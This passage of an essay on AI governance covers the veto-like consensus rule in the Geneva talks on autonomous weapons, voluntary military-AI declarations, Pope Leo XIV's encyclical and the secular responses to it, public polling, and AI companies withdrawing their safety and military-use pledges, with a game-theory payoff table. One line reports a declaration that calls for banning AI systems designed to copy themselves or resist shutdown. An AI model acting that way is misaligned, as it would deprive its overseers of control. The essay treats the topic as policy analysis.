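The convention works by consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no member objects. Suppose 127 states want to ban drones from attacking people and one state will accept nothing beyond existing law. The ban would pass under majority voting, but under consensus the text would repeat existing law, whether the ban had 127 supporters or 64.

On 3 September, In den Bosch described a dispute over wording, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph. Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things, and regretted its loss, but neither Austria nor Brazil blocked the report. States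 that want strong rules are in a weak position here because vetoing a weak text would leave them without any text.

Observers had expected this. In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Two years earlier, Varella had titled an editorial "The Minority Wins Again at the CCW" (2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*).

States may also agree on a word but attach different meanings to it. Before the September report passed, Türkiye put on record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has. It added that control and human judgement are not new legal standards, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Austria regards the same text as a basis for negotiating such a treaty. The constitutional drafters Sunstein describes agreed in the same way, but no court is in place to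 settle this disagreement.

Consensus is also a cruder test than public reason, under which a party cannot veto a norm merely to keep its advantage. In Geneva, any government can block a text without explaining whether it is protecting civilians, its soldiers or its arms exports. Even a lack of objections is weak evidence of acceptance, since a state may let a text through because it expects to ignore it.

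The rule's great merit is that it keeps the states with the weapons in the negotiations. It also produced a ban in 1995, when the convention's members agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet come to rely on these lasers, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon with a gruesome purpose, and armies kept the lasers they use for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomy, by contrast, can be added to almost any weapon, and several armies already regard it as essential against an enemy who jams radio links.

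The United Nations General Assembly has no such veto. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Fewer states spoke for a treaty in Geneva the next month, partly because only 128 belong to the convention. A vote in New York also commits a state to little, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding. The 163 votes are good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit on their own drones.

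### Declarations that anyone may sign

Governments have also tried voluntary commitments. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, but did not invite Russia. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action for states to develop and use military AI responsibly and in line with international law.

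At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review whether AI weapons are legal, put senior officials in charge of high-risk uses, train personnel not to trust the software blindly, and test systems throughout their life. States should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies or partners.

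The Political Declaration is more practical than the September report in some respects. Under it, the officer's superiors would need a tested drone, a trained operator and a way to deactivate the drone. But it does not prohibit any use of AI, and each government judges its own compliance. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington removed that commitment, the most definite in the text, before reopening the declaration for endorsement in November 2023, which shows that even a voluntary text can be weakened while its sponsors seek support.

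The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a longer Blueprint for Action, which restored the sentence on nuclear weapons. Around 60 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, about a third of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles on human responsibility, testing, training and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

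| Text | Supporters | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| US–China statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Not involved |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | About a third of 85 | No | No | No |
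| Convention experts' elements, September 2026 | 128, by consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convention mandate to 2028, November 2026 | Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States had signed before but, under a new administration, did not sign at A Coruña, although the principles there were close to those it had been promoting three years earlier. Strained relations between the United States and its European allies probably made other governments reluctant to sign as well, so the wording alone doesn't explain the low number of signatories. Still, a norm that lapses when one party loses an election has not passed Rawls's test of surviving a change of power.

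States that object to a voluntary declaration can decline to join instead of weakening the text. The declaration may then be more definite, but it covers only states that already agree. Negotiating by consensus keeps the objectors involved, but at the expense of definite wording. The Geneva text is a better guide to what the great powers will accept, while the Political Declaration is a better model for a government writing procedures for its own army.

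### Agreement between rivals

Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained the same idea. China may have disliked other parts of that text, or preferred to make the commitment as an equal of the United States rather than as one of dozens of signatories.

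The two governments could agree to the statement without sharing values. Neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, and each had reason to fear that the other's machine might make a mistake. This is a pure case of the argument from escalation, and the result is a truce in Rawls's sense.

The statement clearly requires a human to make the launch decision, but the two presidents did not address how far AI may shape the advice a leader receives. Suppose an early-warning system reports with 95% confidence that an attack is under way, and a president has six minutes to respond. She would make the decision herself, but with little to go on except the system's assessment. The statement is also a political promise with no inspectors, although the American commitment would become law if Congress kept the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions in the defence bill.

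After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The United States expected the next exchange by November.

Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits any weapon or forbids any use of one. An incident channel could matter in a crisis, though. If the officer's drone strayed across a border and destroyed a foreign patrol, her government would need a quick way to say that nobody had ordered the attack, and the other side would need some reason to believe it. The dialogue did not lead the two governments to support a treaty in Geneva. In September China had asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, and in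 November the United States still opposed negotiations on a binding treaty.

### A treaty without the main powers

If the experts recommend only non-binding measures in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one themselves outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a precedent. A conference convened by the General Assembly adopted it with 122 states in favour.

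The best argument for such a treaty is that its members would get a rule nobody had weakened. They could adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and require their prosecutors to enforce it against manufacturers, exporters and soldiers. The treaty would have some value even if no great power joined, because autonomous drones can be cheap. The UN human rights office has warned that anti-personnel versions may spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

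A treaty may also affect countries that reject it. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many smaller bombs. The United States has not joined, but Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016 after years of criticism and falling orders. Opponents sometimes join later. China and France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades before joining in 1992.

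Sceptics can point to how these treaties have fared under pressure. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in 2025. Several states bordering Russia have also left the mine treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons might bind Austria and New Zealand, which pose little threat with such weapons, while Russia and the United States kept developing them. A small country facing a large army would be giving up weapons it might need in return for promises from states that would not have attacked it anyway.

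Sceptics also argue against negotiating outside the convention. South Korea told the September meeting that splitting the work among several forums would make it less effective. South Africa, which wants negotiations on a treaty, also cautioned against moving them out of the convention. If the treaty's supporters left to negotiate elsewhere, the remaining states could settle on a weaker standard, and an army accused of breaking the treaty could answer that it was following that standard instead. The great powers' absence would make a treaty on frontier AI especially weak, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and the treaty would reach them mainly through their business in member states.

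The strength of these objections depends on what the treaty says. A treaty that only restated humanitarian law would hardly be worth the split, because Russia and the United States already have those duties. A ban on machines that target people would add a duty and give campaigners a category of weapon to stigmatise, as the nuclear taboo and the mine ban did. Investigators would often struggle to show whether a person or the software had chosen the victim, so the ban would change what companies openly sell and armies openly buy more than how an army at war sets the software on drones it already has.

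## The papal encyclical on AI and agreement among rival doctrines

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, belongs to the weapons convention in Geneva and has argued there for years that machines must not decide whom to kill. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV repeated that demand in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a papal letter that is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching. It covers AI in general, from weapons to work. Leo addressed it to everyone, not only the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, as Maryann Cusimano Love points out in Arms Control Today's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). Most of the people he addressed don't recognise his authority, and many don't believe in God, so the letter is a good test of whether outsiders can use norms that come from within a faith.

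### What Leo asks for

Leo is strictest about war. In paragraph 198 he writes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", because moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) draws three demands from paragraph 200 in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026): a clear chain of responsibility must lead to a human being, lethal force must stay under human control, and countries must work together on rules that slow the arms race and protect civilians. Leo also holds the people who design and train these systems responsible. States cut design and development from the Geneva report in September, and the Holy See did not block it.

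Leo's rule clearly forbids a drone that hunts people across a city by itself. It is harder to apply to an officer who sends a drone to patrol a supply road and attack any lorry that matches a profile. She sets the road, the hours and the kind of target, and the drone selects the individual lorries. The patrol breaks the rule if the lethal decision is the choice of each target, but it may not if the lethal decision is the launch. Leo asks for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", which favours the stricter reading, because the officer isn't aware of each choice the drone makes. An army lawyer would still want to know how long and how far the drone may fly.

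Leo also warns that any technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This is also true of artillery and long-range missiles, which no army is likely to give up.

Leo's key word on private power is "disarmed". He said at the launch that he had chosen it deliberately, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Disarming AI, as he uses the term, means rejecting the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", freeing the technology from monopolies and opening it to public debate. He doesn't say how large a company must be to count as a monopoly, or what governments should do about monopolies.

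Leo treats work as something people need to mature and take part in society, as well as a source of income. He accepts financial help for the poor in emergencies but not as a permanent replacement for jobs. In ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, a Catholic analyst of the chip industry infers that the Church would reject a future in which everyone lives on a universal basic income. Leo supports unions, taxation and social protection, and leaves the details to governments, companies and civil society.

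The pope wants effective public oversight wherever AI affects basic rights, with local communities taking part. This follows from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that people should make decisions as close as possible to those affected. ChinaTalk's example is a town that has a say in where a data centre goes and what residents get in return. But subsidiarity doesn't settle which level of government is competent to act. A supporter of state AI laws can cite it against Washington, and a supporter of a treaty can reply that no country can control autonomous weapons alone.

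### Which arguments need Christian premises

Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his own image. He adds that human work in some way continues the Creator's work, and that each person has a vocation to worship that no machine can replace. An atheist has no reason to accept these religious claims.

Other arguments in the letter require no faith. The claim that automated weapons will make wars start faster is a prediction that evidence could disprove. The objection to concentrated power requires only the belief that people with power should answer to those they affect. There is also a secular argument about work, which ChinaTalk traces to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour. Employers who need workers have a reason to treat them decently, which they lose if machines can do the work.

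The argument from conscience is harder to classify. Most people, religious or not, would agree that today's AI systems have no conscience, but Leo goes further. By ChinaTalk's account, he holds that AI cannot think, feel or have a conscience because it is not human, and that any appearance of these is statistical imitation. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, called this position "intellectually flaccid" for not taking the systems' intelligence seriously. ChinaTalk replies that it is a clear position that follows from Catholic belief about the human soul. That is a fair answer to the charge of evasion, but it also means the premise belongs to one faith. The question is not entirely settled even within the Church, since Cardinal Michael Czerny said at the launch that whether advanced AI could be conscious remains open to different interpretations.

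A Catholic who follows Leo and a secular supporter of paragraph 198 support the same rule today, but only the Catholic's support is certain to outlast a change in what people believe about machines. If many people came to believe in 2040 that some machine had sound moral judgement, the Catholic would still refuse to let it kill. A secular supporter who had relied on the machine's lack of conscience would no longer have a reason to refuse, unless she also thought that somebody must be answerable for each death.

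A religious argument restated without God can still depend on a view about how to live that not everyone accepts. For example, a parent who would rather raise children on a basic income can reasonably reject the claim that people need work to flourish. She might still accept the narrower claim that people have little bargaining power when no employer needs them.

### Who accepted which parts

Humanist Perspectives' *‘Magnificent Humanity’* describes a secular humanist's rewrite of all five chapters and the conclusion of the encyclical. The rewrite replaces every theological claim on which an argument depended. The writer, a former Catholic church historian training as a humanist chaplain, concludes that the encyclical's strongest arguments "do not need God to stand". The rewrite shows that a person can hold the encyclical's norms without its theology, but not how many humanists do. The writer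 had help from Claude, which Anthropic makes, so the rewrite is slightly less independent evidence of agreement than it appears.

The article also claims that a moral vision based on "reason alone" is available to everybody. Rawls would have disagreed, because he put secular philosophies on the same footing as religions. A devout Muslim has no more reason to become a humanist than to become a Catholic. She can accept the same rule on lethal decisions as humanists and Catholics for her own reasons, which is all an overlapping consensus requires.

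On the American populist right, the consultant Devan Patel welcomed the letter in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). He found common ground in the protection of children, the value of work and distrust of transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits). He recalled Vice President JD Vance saying in 2025 that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but the Church was. Patel advises clients on dealings between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, so he has an interest in finding agreement among them.

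Patel admits two differences, over military AI and over the wealth and power of technology companies, and calls neither fatal. But the administration would have to give up the most to follow the letter on these two points. Patel also presents Leo's warning about mass data collection as an answer to the Chinese Communist Party, but it applies to U.S. agencies that buy Americans' location records as well.

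Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) supports a treaty on autonomous weapons by citing the passages of the letter that Patel set aside. The grounds are that delegating lethal decisions degrades human dignity and shields leaders from the moral weight of their actions. It also mentions a 2023 statement in which Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups called for action against "killer robots". The rule against letting machines decide to kill is therefore not uniquely Catholic, although groups that sign such a statement probably agreed with it already.

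In *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, Benjamin Jensen, a security analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, urges politicians in both parties to take up Leo's questions. His own proposals, none of which would limit weapons, are grants for testing AI in high-stakes uses, better tracing of minerals mined with forced labour, and new investment in institutions that fight misinformation. A contributor to *American Reflections on Magnifica Humanitas*, on the LPE Project's law and political economy blog, does endorse the rule on lethal decisions, and also reads the encyclical as a justification for European platform regulation and fact-checking, which the Trump administration calls censorship.

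Each of these readers used the letter to support causes they already had reason to favor, so its wide praise is weak evidence of a shared norm. The rule on lethal decisions, the most definite part of the letter, has support from Catholics, a secular humanist and human rights campaigners. But Patel, who speaks for the readers closest to the current American government, lists the military use of AI among the disagreements.

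### Just war and the race with China

Catholic just war doctrine, which goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, permits war only for a just cause, as a last resort and by proportionate means that spare civilians. Pope Francis wrote in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) that it is now very difficult to invoke these criteria. Leo's letter has a similar tone, and in paragraph 192 he calls dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness "far more effective and capable tools" for resolving conflicts.

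A defender of the older doctrine can object that this gives an invaded country too little guidance. After diplomacy failed, Ukraine's government had a duty to protect its people and needed to know which weapons it could rightly use. The defender can also argue that just war doctrine judges a weapon partly by whether it spares civilians, so if an autonomous weapon killed fewer of them, a commander might be obliged to use it. Leo answers in paragraph 198 that moral judgement is not a kind of calculation. On that view, a better record of sparing civilians could never justify letting the machine decide.

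The two sides agree more on practice than on theory. Paragraph 200 sets conditions for the use of force without forbidding it entirely, and the American bishops present them as limits that countries can and must keep. An officer who thinks Leo is naive about war can accept a chain of responsibility and human control without changing her mind about when a country may fight.

The letter is weaker on the argument that governments and companies use most often, that rivals will build the technology if they don't. ChinaTalk's writer, though sympathetic, had expected more than the single paragraph Leo gives it. The writer suggests that the Church wants to stay out of the quarrel between America and China, and that Catholic ethics puts right action ahead of consequences. That might satisfy a Catholic, but a defence minister who believes restraint would give a worse regime the advantage can state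 that reason publicly, and the letter contains little to answer it. The argument from escalation would work better here because it appeals to her fear of an accidental war with that regime.

### An Anthropic co-founder at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. Leo thanked him by name and accepted his "invitation to walk together". Olah acknowledged that every AI company works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Wagman (2026) quotes a similar admission from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Both men accepted Leo's worry about private power, at least in words.

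The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises the letter but calls Olah's appearance a "fundamentally hollow gesture" by a company polishing its image as the lesser evil. ChinaTalk rejects the stronger claim that the Church had partnered with Anthropic, because the letter criticises companies like Anthropic. It thinks Anthropic most likely explained the technology to the Church, as firms do for governments that want to regulate them. Even if that guess is right, the appearance can still improve Anthropic's image. ChinaTalk itself says people listen to the Pope on AI because he isn't trying to sell them anything, and a company that appears beside him can gain some of that trust.

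The appearance was also well timed for Anthropic, which was then suing the American government. Catholic theologians have told the D.C. Circuit that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. That fairly describes its refusal to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but its norms differ from Leo's. Anthropic could drop its refusal on weapons once Claude became reliable enough, whereas Leo's objection would stand however reliable the system was. Its surveillance limit protects only Americans, while Leo insists that "each" person counts. The company also let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and it competes in the race for more powerful systems, which Leo condemns.

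However, association with the pope can hurt a company later. If Anthropic dropped its limit on weapons, critics would quote Olah's speech and Leo's thanks, and the company would look worse than a rival that had not attended.

The Contrarian, citing the National Catholic Reporter, notes that Anthropic has not signed another Vatican document on ethical AI. That document is probably the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Signing it has not proved much about a company's conduct either. Microsoft signed it in February 2020, endorsing principles that include privacy, and the following year began working with Unit 8200 to move Israeli intelligence material to its cloud.

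### The Faith-AI Covenant

Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI also met religious leaders in New York in 2026 for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. The organiser was the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group founded in 2018 to involve religious leaders in work on extremism, trafficking and child protection. It plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*.

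Joanna Shields, a partner in the alliance and a former executive at Google and Facebook, argues that regulation can't keep up with AI. The alliance aims for a shared set of ethical standards. Religious leaders have some claim to help write these standards, since billions of people look to them for moral guidance and few of those people had any part in designing AI systems. Anthropic had already consulted some religious leaders on the written principles it trains Claude to follow. Shields has a business interest in the issue because she also runs a firm that advises governments and companies on AI.

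Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called the talks "at best a distraction" from questions about regulation and power. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that talk of ethical AI hides the question of whether companies should build some systems at all. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, saw "some aspect of PR" in the meeting and an attempt to rebuild lost trust.

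Chowdhury's objection doesn't apply to religious involvement in general, since Leo calls for public control of AI and Human Rights Watch used his letter to press for a treaty. The objection is stronger against private meetings whose defenders start from the premise that the law is too slow. A company can attend such meetings without promising anything. The Covenant would become more than publicity if a company accepted a standard from it that ruled out something profitable and the religious leaders were willing to say publicly when the company broke it.

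### Three statements without theology

Boyd's institute has also built coalitions. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until the public strongly supports building such systems and scientists broadly agree that they can be safe and controllable. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

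People as far apart as Bannon and Rice could sign the statement partly because it is so short. It addresses Baker's question about what companies should not build, but it doesn't cover most of the uses of AI that governments are disputing now. A security agency could profile a whole city with an ordinary model without violating it. The condition about public support is also vague, since the statement doesn't specify who would measure support or how much is enough.

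A month earlier, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa had presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and individual employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Its organisers suggest examples such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the call itself leaves governments to decide what to prohibit. Two days after Ressa's presentation, the White House's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In November 2026, weeks before the call's deadline, the governments in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to finish their work on autonomous weapons alone.

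The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute also helped to organise, is much longer. Bannon and Rice signed again, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence and adds a ban on systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. It also opposes AI monopolies and calls for children's products to be tested before release and for developers to be legally liable.

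Much of the declaration resembles the encyclical that followed two months later. This resemblance is better evidence of agreement across doctrines than the humanist rewrite, which started from Leo's text. The two documents aren't wholly independent, though, because the institute had been seeking out religious leaders for some time. The declaration is also least specific where governments are least willing to yield. For example, it demands meaningful human control over AI, but a general who sends out the officer's drone would say she already meets that demand.

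None of the three texts binds its signatories to do anything. Bannon and Rice gave up nothing by signing, and neither had to vote on a budget or turn down a contract.

### When the question names a cost or a president

American voters also agree across party lines when the question is general. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The Future of Life Institute, which had an obvious interest in the result, released a poll of 2,000 adults with its superintelligence statement, in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or none ever.

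Agreement can hold despite a mild drawback. In spring 2025 Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI quickly with fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. But slower development is a drawback that few people can picture, and many who fear AI may see it as a benefit.

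In 2013 Charli Carpenter had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. Of those surveyed, 55% were opposed and 26% in favour, with opposition on both the left and the right. Michael Horowitz varied the circumstances in survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. Governments would be asking for the weapons in these same circumstances. The surveys about bombing Iran showed the same pattern.

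Republicans and Democrats answer differently when a survey question names the government, even if no cost is mentioned. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump was president, and the two parties had just reported nearly identical levels of concern about AI.

Views on surveillance also shift with the party that holds the presidency. Pew found that the share of Republicans worried about how the government uses people's data rose from 63% in 2019, under Trump, to 77% in 2023, under Biden, while Democrats hardly changed. In earlier polls, both parties shifted. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats said it was acceptable for the National Security Agency to secretly monitor calls and emails. In June 2013, under Obama, Pew and the Washington Post asked 1,004 adults about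 the agency's tracking of millions of phone records, and 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found it acceptable. The two programmes differed, and only the later question mentioned court orders. That milder wording should have raised acceptance in both parties, but acceptance fell by 23 points among Republicans and rose by 27 among Democrats.

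## Company pledges under commercial pressure

Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each withdrew a limit it had publicly announced. By then, OpenAI's and Google's limits stood in the way of military work they wanted, and Anthropic's stood in the way of keeping up with competitors. Such changes are easier to detect than shifts in voters' views on surveillance, which can go unnoticed until the next poll, because anyone can compare versions of a published pledge.

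### Three pledges before and after

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses, as well as weapons development. Its replacement prohibits using the service "to harm yourself or others", and gives developing or using weapons as an example. The old policy barred an army from using the service either to run its payroll or to choose targets. The new one allows the payroll work, and an army's lawyers could argue about whether help with choosing targets counts as harm.

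OpenAI told The Intercept, which had noticed the edit, that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. A few days later at Davos, Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, said people had taken the blanket ban to rule out work that OpenAI approved of, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. That would justify adding exceptions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI deleted the whole ban. By the end of 2024 the company was working with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones.

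Google pledged in 2018 not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The pledge followed protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win.

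Google had probably given up revenue because of its old pledge. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have withdrawn even without the pledge.

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

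Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand that same week. The company gave up a limit on its own research but kept a limit on its customers at considerable expense, so pledges do not always give way to money. Anthropic could refuse and still keep building better models, whereas with a long pause it might have lost its place among the leading companies.

Each of these revisions made it harder for outsiders to tell when the company had broken its word, though a company should be able to change a rule that turns out to be foolish. Outsiders can easily establish whether a customer is military, but whether oversight is "appropriate" or a lead is "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the company makes that judgement first.

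### What the scoring studies measure

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would develop watermarks for AI-generated images, publicly report flaws in their technology and let independent experts carry out some of their security tests, according to O'Brien and Miller. Eight more joined in September, when the White House called the promises "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

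*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

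A zero on this rubric means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with strong security may have good reasons not to describe it. The scores also have no baseline. Companies were already testing their models before 2023, and the study can't show how much they would have done without the promises. The study's clearest finding is that the public cannot check most of what companies promised.

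The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signers promised to publish, by February 2025, the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks it counted against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored only 52%.

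The study rates only documents, so a company that is careful in practice but has a thin document would score badly. Its criteria are also stricter than anything the companies signed, and SaferAI, the nonprofit behind it, campaigns for stricter rules. Even so, it found that nearly every framework failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, which bears directly on the Seoul promise. Without such a threshold, nobody can show that a company has crossed it. Anthropic's framework had been more explicit than most about stopping, and its February 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul.

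A company can dispute an alleged breach of its pledges, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and no court or auditor was responsible for settling the dispute.

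### A payoff table for two firms

Kaplan and Hassabis both justified their changes by pointing to competitors. A simple model shows when that is a good reason and what could be done about it. Suppose two AI companies have each promised not to sell software that profiles every adult in a city. The table gives invented earnings for one company, in hundreds of millions of dollars, including the value of its reputation. The same figures apply to its rival.

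| What the firm does | If the rival keeps its promise | If the rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 10 | 2 |
| Breaks it, when the market is small | 8 | 5 |
| Breaks it, when the market is large | 13 | 5 |

When the market is small, a firm earns more by keeping its promise if its rival does too (10 rather than 8), but more by breaking it if its rival breaks its own (5 rather than 2). Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each firm wants to keep its promise but needs to be confident that the other will do the same. With these numbers, the firm does better to keep its promise only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so, since at exactly 60% both choices earn 6.8 on average.

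In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote in a letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". If they were right, the companies could have solved much of the problem by telling one another their limits.

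When the market is large, a firm has a reason to break its promise even if it is certain that its rival will keep its own. Breaking the promise earns the firm 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its promise, and 5 instead of 2 if it doesn't. The firm gains 3 either way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms break their promises and earn 5, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them.

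If an auditor catches half of all breaches and each one caught carries a penalty of 8, the average penalty per breach is 4. This lowers the payoff from breaking the promise in the large market to 9 or 1, depending on what the rival does. Keeping the promise earns 10 or 2, so it is the better choice in either case. If the auditor catches only a quarter of breaches, the average penalty falls to 2 and breaking the promise becomes the better choice again. Better detection and heavier penalties can substitute for each other, as long as the average penalty per breach is more than 3.

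An audit without a penalty can solve the assurance problem by showing each firm that the other is keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an audit can help only if the firms face the same choice repeatedly. A firm caught after one round of cheating would have gained 3, but it would earn 5 less in every later round if its rival then stopped holding back.

This threat means little to an executive who thinks one company or country is about to win for good, because there would be no later rounds. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes an AI race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the winner's advantage is one of four quantities that determine whether rivals can agree to pause. According to the article, President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" sets that advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room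 for agreement.

Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers by breaking a public promise. But a company that edits the promise first is much harder to accuse of deception.

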